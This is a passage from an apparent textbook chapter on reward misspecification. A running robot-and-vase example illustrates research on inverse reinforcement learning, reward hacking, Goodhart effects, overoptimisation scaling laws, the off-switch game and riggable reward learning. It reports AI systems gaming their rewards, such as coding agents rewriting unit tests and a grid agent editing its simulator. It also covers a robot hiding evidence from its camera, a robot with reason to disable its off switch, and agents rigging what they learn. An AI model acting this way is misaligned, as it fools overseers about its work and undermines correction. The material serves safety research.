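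The gap grows with the size of the changes, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can matter. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small the error, the inferred reward can be at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the two are almost unrelated. The proof covers any model of the person whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, which includes all the standard models.

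They prove the same for errors about how the world works, using a slippery floor as an example. When Alice tries to go right, she is equally likely to move straight right or along either of the two rightward diagonals. One reward function gives 3 for straight right and 0 for each diagonal. Another gives −3 for straight right and 3 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so her behaviour can't show which one she has. On a dry floor, where she always moves straight right, the first function rewards going right and the second penalises it.

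Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be enough. If Alice is almost indifferent between two routes, a slight miscount of how often she takes each can reverse the machine's inference about which she prefers. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't prevent this, because a reward can be large in ways that never affect her behaviour and still leave her nearly indifferent.

### When small errors stay small

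Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a nearly correct model can lead to a very wrong reward, but their proof builds an unnatural person, who behaves as the model predicts except for exaggerated preferences for the exact actions that happen to be in the data. For better-behaved people, they show that

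average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model

The model's error is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real choices, averaged over the situations the person meets. This is 0 for a perfect model and about 0.01 if the model gives a 57% probability to a choice the person makes 50% of the time. The constant c measures how strongly the reward weights affect the probabilities of actions. The bound requires c to be above zero, which roughly means that an action can't become less likely and then more likely again as a weight rises. Hong and colleagues found a 3 × 3 grid where this condition fails, because going up is best when a weight is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

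The bound can be fairly loose. For Alice's choice between the two routes, with β = 1 and a vase weight between −5 and 0, c is about 0.018. A model error of 0.01 allows an error of about 1 in the vase weight. In a room without vases, c is zero, so the bound places no limit on this error.

Hong and colleagues then tested some realistic mistakes. In small grids, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about the near future. In the game Lunar Lander, they misjudged the thrust or were still learning to play. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the assumed model of the person. The researchers also trained a program to imitate 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash early because they didn't allow for gravity. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the assumed model moved from near-perfect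 play towards this imitation.

This is encouraging, but the tests were easy because each had one unknown number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, that clearly affected behaviour. The researchers also improved their model by mixing in imitation of the real players, and someone who doesn't know Alice's biases has no such method.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function, while Skalse and Abate's examples depend on reward functions that the data can't distinguish. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' assumption usually fails in practice, and they also object to measuring error by the straight-line distance between weights. Both objections are fair for a machine that considers every possible reward function. They are weaker when the reward has only a few weights and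 each one visibly changes what the person does. Small errors in the model of the person should then usually cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. If they are Boltzmann-rational, the error in the inferred reward is bounded, and the bound depends on how often they visit each state. If we know only that their average regret shrinks to zero, no such bound is guaranteed, because they may reveal too little about the options they reject. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies machines that must estimate the state of the world because they observe only part of it. Errors in that estimate add a bounded term to the reward error, separate from the usual error from limited data.

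A prior can also help. Skalse and Abate study the worst case, but they note that a model may only need to be robust on a set of likely rewards. If the true reward has a 95% chance of being in that set, and the machine picks a reward from the set, the inferred reward will be close to the true one with at least 95% probability. In the hall example, the two rewards differed by 10 points only because the changes were as large as 1,000. If the prior rules out changes larger than 10, the same mistake about the discount factor shifts the comparison by at most 0.1, which is too little to send the robot through the vase.

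## What optimising a misspecified reward can cost

Alice loses 4 points because she forgot the vase. In general, the loss from a wrong reward depends on the kind of mistake, what the robot can do and how hard it optimises.

### Three kinds of mistake

The table shows three mistakes that lead the robot to the same accident.

| Mistake | What the specified reward includes about the vase | What the robot does | Specified return | True return |
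|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted feature | Nothing | Walks through the vase | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong trade-off | −0.5 for a broken vase | Walks through the vase | 5.5 | 1 |
| Correlation that breaks | −5 if the robot's camera records broken glass | Turns its camera away and walks through the vase | 6 | 1 |

In the second case, Alice remembered the vase but undervalued it. The robot will spare the vase when both routes are equally long, which it has no reason to do in the first case. The third reward has the right weight, but it measures the glass the camera records instead of the vases the robot breaks. The two are perfectly correlated as long as the robot keeps its camera pointed ahead, so Alice could test the reward for weeks and find nothing wrong. The correlation breaks once the robot searches for ways to raise its score and finds that it controls the camera. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating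 Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* recounts an older version of this example, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess and might close its cameras.

A small mistake in the specified reward can still lead to a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that can earn a large reward M at a final goal, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. An intermediate goal on the way is useful only for reaching the final one. If the specified reward wrongly gives the agent M/20 for each moment at the intermediate goal, the agent maximises that reward by staying there forever.

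### Leaving out what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that omit features people care about. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but the specified reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If its optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes.

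Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The specified reward covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose the four attributes start at 3, 3, 6.4 and 6.4, so utility is 18.8. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and utility peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. But the system keeps shifting them until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two fall to 0, which lowers utility to 14.1.

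The damage stops there because pushing diversity below zero frees no further resources under this constraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about worlds where the robot can keep going. Pick any level of utility u, however low. Optimising any incomplete reward will eventually take the person to u or below, given two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is closed and bounded. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
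- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use each add up across attributes and each extra unit of an attribute brings less utility for the resources it uses than the last. It fails if the robot can keep trading one attribute for another indefinitely, at a constant rate that leaves the person equally well off.

The second condition fails for Alice's vase because it can break only once, so the shortcut can lose her at most 4 points. The theorem is more relevant to a system that can keep depleting something she cares about, such as her savings.

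### Almost any mistake can be exploited

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a wrong reward is completely safe to optimise. It calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the specified reward and the true reward are unhackable, raising the specified return can never lower the true return.

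Unhackability is an extremely strict requirement. When the robot can choose any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them gives every policy the same return.

Suppose Alice gives broken vases a weight of −6 when her true weight is −5. Going round, going through and staying put then return 5, 0 and 0 under the specified reward, and 5, 1 and 0 under the true one. The two rewards don't rank any pair of these options in opposite orders, but they can disagree when the robot chooses at random. A robot that goes round with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put averages 0.5 under both rewards. This policy is better than going through under the specified reward (0.5 against 0) but worse under the true one (0.5 against 1).

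The proof uses the same trick. It places each policy on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The shortcut is at 0 under the specified reward and at 0.2 under the true one. A mixture of the best and worst policies at 0.1, halfway between these values, must then beat the shortcut under the specified reward and lose to it under the true one. Such a reversal is impossible only if every policy has the same position on the scale under both rewards, in which case both rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose afresh in each state, and to sets that contain only nearly optimal policies.

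The theorem doesn't measure how much harm a hack does, though. A robot that fully optimises the weight of −6 goes round the vase, exactly as Alice wants. Among policies within 0.05 of the best specified return, switching to one that scores higher can leave her worse off by at most 0.01. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train policies in a controlled setting and having people validate those policies before deployment. This seems right to me. The theorem does rule out writing a reward for a narrow task that can never conflict with a person's wider wishes.

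If the robot has only finitely many policies to choose from, however, some reward function is always unhackable with respect to the true one without being equivalent to it or trivial. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that their correction avoids hacking in this sense when the set of policies contains only the best policy for their corrected reward and a reference policy.

### A theorem about catastrophe

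*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe under almost any fixed reward that judges only outcomes. The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is a policy chosen with no information about the world or the true reward, such as a robot that falls over and lies there, which achieves nothing but does little harm. The second is a capable agent that optimises a reward unrelated to the true one. This could be terrible, because the agent rearranges the world for some arbitrary purpose. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between these two baselines.

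The main theorem puts a minimum on how much information the specified reward must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / p

Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the largest of these probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v, where v is the average true reward from optimising the best unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. Intuitively, the specified reward has to pick out a safe outcome, which takes about D bits. Since most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, it has to pick out roughly 1/p safe outcomes, so that there are backups.

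If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward must contain at least 4 million bits (half a megabyte) about what the person wants. Alice isn't going to write that much, but a company that trains a reward model on human comparisons might collect enough.

The paper gets a prohibitive figure by suggesting that it could take terabytes to specify one outcome, and that the plan might need millions or billions of them. For D to be a terabyte, v would have to be about one half to the power of 16 trillion. This is conceivable if outcomes are long recordings of the world, since nearly all possible recordings are random noise. But then most of the bits would only specify that the recording should look like the world rather than noise, and an agent could learn that without Alice's input.

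The theorem doesn't allow for this kind of learning because it assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Alice's weight of −5, by contrast, applies to every outcome with a broken vase. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes that share a reward, and p then refers to whole groups. The paper argues that this won't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for small groups of near-identical outcomes. But if even one group is broad enough to be almost always attainable, such as "the robot reaches the door and nothing breaks", 1/p is close to 1 and the contingency plan becomes trivial.

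Another premise is that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain. This is doubtful in a house that people have arranged to suit themselves, and the robot could learn from an unbroken vase because people had arranged the house that way. The last two premises are that the reward is fixed in advance and that the agent optimises it fully. The paper recommends relaxing these, by letting the agent keep learning what people want or by limiting its capabilities. It also proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, optimising some specified reward by some limited amount does better than the uninformed policy, as long as the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good in the real environment. The proof doesn't show how to find the right amount.

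I think the theorem shows that competence can make a fixed reward more dangerous, but its assumption about generalisation is too strong to establish that catastrophe is the normal result.

### Editing the tests

The paper's main example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes.

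*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* likens this to recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark scores. It cites Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026), whose ImpossibleBench measures how prone language models are to exploiting test cases. The specified reward is the share of tests that pass, and the true reward is working software. If a program passes eight tests out of ten and the agent rewrites the other two so that they pass, the specified reward rises from 0.8 to 1 but the software is no better.

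Researchers often detect overoptimisation by checking whether the specified return rises while the true return falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this test misses exploits that were there from the beginning and exploits that leave quality unchanged, as in the unit test example.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why this happens to reward functions.

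The robot's policy is a set of three probabilities, for going round the vase, going through it and staying put. These add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle. The specified returns for the three options are 5, 6 and 0 respectively. Suppose the policy starts in the middle of the triangle, with a probability of one third for each option, and always moves in the direction that raises the specified return fastest.

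| Stage | Round | Through | Stay | Specified return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Reaches the edge of the triangle | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

At first the robot mostly learns not to stay put, which raises both the specified and the true return. Once the probability of staying put reaches zero, it can raise the specified return only by replacing trips round the vase with trips through it, which lowers the true return. In larger environments the triangle becomes a many-sided shape, with more edges where the robot's learning can turn away from what the person wants.

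The specified return also rises more slowly after each bend, and Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. Their rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two reward functions, which is a STARC metric in another form. Training should stop as soon as

(specified return gained) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (size of the specified reward)

For Alice's two rewards, the angle is about 58 degrees and the right-hand side is 3.9. The robot gains 4.5 per unit of distance on the way to the edge but only 0.7 along it, so it should stop at the edge. It could safely continue only if Alice knew the angle was below about 9 degrees. Stopping leaves her with 2.8 points, which is better than 1 but much less than the 5 she would get if the robot went round.

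Karwowski and colleagues tested random pairs of rewards in grids, trees and random environments, and the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were close. The rule is therefore most attractive when a fall would do a lot of harm. It doesn't protect people who set θ too low, as anyone who estimates θ in rooms without vases will.

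### Why a good fit to the data is not enough

A learned reward can match its training data almost perfectly and still be dangerous to optimise, because the optimised robot's behaviour follows a different distribution from the behaviour in the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a central tension in the method, since people first estimate the objective from data, then choose a policy to maximise that estimate.

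Suppose one in a thousand of the routes in the training data breaks a vase, and the learned reward is wrong by 5 on those routes and right on all the others. Its mean squared error is 25/1,000 = 0.025, which looks excellent. But the robot takes the vase-breaking shortcut every time, a thousand times as often as it appears in the data, and loses 4 points each time.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves an upper bound on regret that depends on the error on the training distribution and on a *coverage factor*. This factor measures how well the training distribution covers the policies between the best policy for the learned reward and the best policy for the true reward. If rewards are bounded, the error is too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large.

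Choosing among more options can also lead to a worse choice, because the option with the highest estimated value is often overestimated. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) used an imperfect learned evaluator to pick the best policy from a pool. When the pool grew from 8 policies to 32, average regret rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on one simulated walking task but fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001 on a running task.

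The policy trained alongside a learned reward may not reveal the problem either. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that a learned reward can fail when people reuse it to train a new policy from scratch.

### Measuring overoptimisation

In an early experimental study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote misspecified rewards by hand for several quite different environments and trained agents on them. Skalse and colleagues counted reward hacking in 5 of the 9 settings. In some cases, the true return at first rose along with the return under the misspecified reward, then suddenly collapsed.

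Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as the specified reward. They then optimised against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

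They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. For best-of-n, the gain in true reward followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and falls to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

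Larger reward models and more comparison data both led to higher true scores, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early.

Independent Gaussian noise in the small model's scores can't explain the whole curve. Suppose each score is the true reward plus such noise, and the true reward is also Gaussian, with the same variance. Answers that score 4 above the mean then have an average true reward only 2 above the mean. The true reward still rises with the score, at half the rate, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the fall, such as a different kind of noise.

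The problem also affects methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the language model directly on comparisons and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning fits their results too.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide one. In a model where the true rewards of answers are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, they prove that

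gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the limit on how far the language model may move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Nobody has any information about the rest, so the model can't do better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared.

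If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The formula also suggests optimising harder as pM grows, with K rising in line with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, along with smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. It held with noisy labels and for both optimisation methods they tried.

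These careful measurements cover only part of the problem. In both studies the large model's labels are correct by definition, so the small models' errors come from limited data and capacity. Alice's mistake is different, because if the people who compare answers all overlook the same thing, more comparisons will reproduce the omission more precisely.

### When an imperfect reward is good enough

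Some omissions are harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the specified reward includes only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two combinations in the wrong order. If it includes only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two more. Roughly, omissions are safe if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing that remains. Omitting Alice's vase fails this test because the vase matters five times as much as a step.

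Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, any gain in an incomplete reward is a real gain. Such a robot is hard to build, since nobody has a list of what to leave alone. They also consider a person who keeps updating the reward. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, the person can guarantee improvement by always rewarding the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. In the recommender example, this would mean switching the reward to diversity and well-being once those fell below 5. Combining both ideas, with the right choice of attributes at each update, leads to the best possible state.

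An imperfect reward can even be better for training than the true one, often because the true reward comes too rarely to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that a true measure of success might give 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so designers often replace it with a reward that gives more frequent feedback.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason. It studies policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, the push towards an option is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose an untrained robot goes through the vase half the time, goes round it once in a thousand attempts and otherwise stays put. Its average true return is about 0.5. The push towards the shortcut is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25,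 and the push towards the way round is 0.001 × (5 − 0.5) = 0.0045, about 55 times weaker. The robot therefore gets good at the shortcut first, and it may take a very long time to switch to the way round, because a policy that nearly always does the same thing gets very little push in any direction.

Now suppose Alice specifies −6 for the vase, so that the shortcut returns 0. The way round is then the only option that beats the average, so the robot heads straight for it. This reward counted as hackable earlier. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily large if the best option starts out rare enough.

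Another experiment tested this on a small language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half the reward for meeting either one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for meeting both taught it both. But in some cases partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

Other errors in the reward hardly matter. An option that the model almost never tries has little influence on training, even if its reward is far too high. But this is guaranteed only for a limited period, and the longer training lasts, the rarer the option has to be at the start for the guarantee to hold.

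It is hard to judge a reward model by counting its mistakes, because some mistakes can be harmless. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and adjusted the usual accuracy score to ignore errors that their theory predicts are harmless. The adjusted score usually predicted the reward model that would produce the best language model more accurately than the original score did, but its correlation with the improvement in true reward was still below 0.4.

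## Acting on a belief that may leave out the true reward

Whatever evidence the robot uses, it still has to choose a route. In most of the examples so far, it took the route with the highest expected return, which meant planning with the mean reward. When rewards are linear in features, the reason is simple. If w is the list of weights and φ the feature totals of a route, then

average of (w·φ) = (average of w)·φ

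because the route collects the same features whatever the weights are. The spread of the robot's belief therefore has no effect.

Suppose three robots know the door and step weights, and their beliefs about the vase weight have the same mean, −0.5. The first is certain of −0.5. The second gives 0 a probability of 0.9 and −5 a probability of 0.1. The third gives 0 a probability of 0.99 and −50 a probability of 0.01. All three expect 5.5 points from the shortcut and 5 from the way round, so they walk through the vase. The third does so despite a 1% chance of ending up 49 points worse off than if it had gone round.

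### Planning for the worst case

This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their Lavaland robots plan for the worst case. Each robot scores a route by its lowest return under any of the sampled rewards, then takes the route with the highest score. The second robot above would score the way round at 5 and the way through at 1, so it would go round and leave the vase intact.

The result depends on where the robot sets each reward's zero point, which is usually arbitrary. For example, one robot might count broken vases, with a weight of 0 or −5, while another counts whole vases, with a weight of 0 or 5.

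| What the robot counts | Return, way round | Return, way through | Worst cases | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken vases | 5 or 5 | 6 or 1 | 5 and 1 | Round |
| Whole vases | 5 or 10 | 6 or 6 | 5 and 6 | Through |

Both robots have the same beliefs about Alice, under which the shortcut is either 1 point better than the way round or 4 points worse. Expected-return planning depends only on such differences, so both robots would choose the same route if they used it. But a worst-case planner compares a return under one reward function with a return under another, and nothing determines how the two scales should be aligned.

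Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first gives the starting state a value of zero under every candidate reward. In Alice's room, this makes both robots go round the vase, since the vase is whole at the start. More generally, it makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. The second gives a value of zero to the average features from the training environment, so the robot falls back on the behaviour it would have shown there. The third compares each route with all the others available under the same reward. The second did best in their tests, which they think is because the test maps were similar to the training map. They expected the right reference point to vary with the situation.

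They also had to decide whether to use one worst reward for the whole route or a separate one for each step. Suppose a route breaks a vase and then a bowl, and the sample contains one reward that takes off 5 points for vases only and another that takes off 5 for bowls only. Using a single worst reward takes 5 points off the route's score, while using a separate one for each step takes off 10. The stepwise version was substantially more robust, probably because it only requires each danger to be penalised by at least one sampled reward, whereas the other version requires a single sampled reward that penalises every danger.

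Worst-case planning also avoids good surprises, like the unfamiliar pot of gold mentioned earlier, however unlikely the danger is. If an object is almost certainly worth 20 points but has a one in a thousand chance of being worth −5, a worst-case planner still leaves it alone whenever its sample contains the bad reward. Asking Alice about the object would be sensible, but neither rule allows for this.

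### What a chance to learn adds

The averaging argument assumes that the robot can't learn anything more about the reward before it acts, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out. If it can ask, the spread of its belief starts to matter. The most it should pay for a complete and honest answer is

(average return if it learns the weights first) − (best average return without learning them)

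Alice's answer is worth nothing to the robot that is certain of −0.5. The robot with a probability of 0.1 on −5 would take the shortcut if Alice didn't mind and go round if she did, for an average of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9. It averages 5.5 without asking, so the answer is worth 0.4 points. For the robot with a probability of 0.01 on −50, the answer is worth 0.49 points. All three robots have the same mean and would take the same route if they couldn't ask.

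Waiting can be worthwhile for the same reason. If Alice is on her way home and each minute of delay reduces the reward by 0.1 points, the second robot should be willing to wait up to four minutes for her answer. In the meantime it should prefer actions that preserve its later choices. For example, it should leave the vase intact, because it can still break the vase after hearing from her but couldn't mend a broken one. The kitchen robot that Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested stopped after making dough for this reason.

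### The off-switch game

Being switched off is also a source of information. In the off-switch game, a robot has a plan and can carry it out without consulting anyone, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a person decides whether to let it proceed. Let U be the plan's true value to the person, where switching off has a value of zero.

If the person always decides correctly, deferring gives the robot U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, as the gain over the better of its other two options, and show that

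Δ = the smaller of (average gain from good plans) and (average loss from bad plans)

Each average counts plans of the other kind as zero. Δ is therefore never negative, and it is positive if the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad. The robot wants to keep its off switch because it expects Alice to use it only when that is better for her.

Suppose someone has blocked the way round the vase, so the robot can only break the vase or stay put. Breaking it is still worth 6 points plus the vase weight, which comes to 1 point if the weight is −5 and −44 points if it is −50. The table shows the robot's expected reward from acting, from deferring to a faultless Alice, and from deferring to a Boltzmann-rational Alice with β = 1.

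| Belief about the vase weight | Act | Defer to a faultless Alice | Defer to an Alice who slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on −5, 0.01 on −50 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Certain of −5 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The robot in the first row defers in both cases. The robot in the second row acts without asking, because it gains nothing by deferring to a faultless Alice and loses by deferring to a fallible one, who would wrongly stop a plan worth 1 point about 27% of the time. More generally, a robot in this game that is certain of the reward should defer only to a perfectly rational person.

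Suppose Alice's true weight is −50. Both robots believe that −5 is almost certainly right, but the first asks and Alice stops it, while the second breaks the vase and loses 44 points. If the second robot saw her reaching for the switch, it would assume she was making a mistake. The robots act differently only because the first assigns 1% probability to −50. With the fallible Alice, any probability above about 0.6% would have been enough to make it ask.

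The main objection to relying on uncertainty for safety is that a robot has no reason to defer if its prior gives no probability to its plan being harmful, however uncertain it is about everything else. Suppose its prior gives equal probability to vase weights of −2 and −5. The robot is unsure what Alice wants, but breaking the vase gains 4 points under the first weight and 1 under the second, so it expects no benefit from letting her correct it.

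More evidence makes this worse, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero and the robot's belief shifts towards whichever of its candidates fits best. If Alice spares a vase 50 times when the two routes are equally long, the probability that the weight is −5 rises from 0.5 to about 0.998. Correct data from Alice has then made the robot nearly certain of a weight that is wrong by a factor of ten.

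Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of a misspecified model to future work, so the game doesn't resolve the objection. But the robot doesn't need the exact true reward in its prior, which narrows the objection. It only needs to assign some probability to the plan being bad. For example, a probability of 3% on −20 would also make it defer to the fallible Alice, even though −20 is wrong too. The designer can easily arrange this with a feature for vases and a wide prior on its weight. It is much harder if the robot has no such feature, because no choice of weights makes breaking the vase look bad.

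A designer could respond by making the robot less sure of everything, but this has costs. If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² × (average sensitivity of the person's decision to U) − |μ| × (probability that they overrule the robot's best guess)

The first term is the benefit from the person's decisions tracking what the plan is worth. The second is how much the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain what the plan is worth, and smaller when the person decides badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

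They also simulated a designer who sets how uncertain the robot is about an unknown customer. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced, more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. In the game, the robot can learn about the reward only through the switch. They acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself.

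### A robot that can influence its own evidence

A robot that is learning its reward function has a reason to ask people what they want, but it can also have a reason to tamper with the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function and optimise it at the same time. The agent's score depends on which reward function it ends up learning, so it may try to learn the one that is easiest to satisfy.

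Their example is a child who is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever career that parent recommends as its reward function. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker reward pays 10 and the doctor reward pays 1. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the reward function it ends up with on average. Whether the child's process is riggable depends on what the parents would answer:

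- If the mother is certain to recommend banking and the father medicine, the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing a parent.
- If each parent is independently equally likely to recommend either, it is unriggable. The chance of each career is one half, whichever parent the child asks.
- If the parents always agree, it is also *uninfluenceable*. Their answer is a fact about the world, which the child can discover but not change.

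A riggable process can make an agent choose an action that gives it less reward whichever reward function is right. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking her gives one point less than asking the father under both the banker reward and the doctor reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can be made to cause this kind of certain loss by relabelling its reward functions, and that unriggable processes never cause it.

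An unriggable process can still be unsafe. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it gets a point if the other side wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

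The researchers also trained agents in a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared an ordinary agent, which learns from whichever parent it visits first, with an agent that uses what the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents answer | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, correct reward | Agent that uses the mother's answer |
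|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to give either answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will answer but walks over to ask her anyway, because only the visit changes its reward function. In the second, it knows that both parents would recommend medicine, so it avoids them. Until it asks, it counts the money as worth half of 10. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and when the parents disagree it gets the wrong career.

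The second agent illustrates a general fix. A machine told to maximise the reward that people will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the reward they would have written had they never turned it on. Armstrong and colleagues show that the same construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but somebody has to define the imagined situation in advance. A process that people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable, although people may want to be able to modify it to correct mistakes.

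### What a proper prior prevents

Alice's robot could also rig its evidence if its update rule were crude enough to depend only on which way she walks. The robot could block the way round so that she has to go through the vase, and the rule would lower the probability of −5 from 0.10 to 0.003. The robot would then estimate that the shortcut is worth 5.99 points instead of 5.5.

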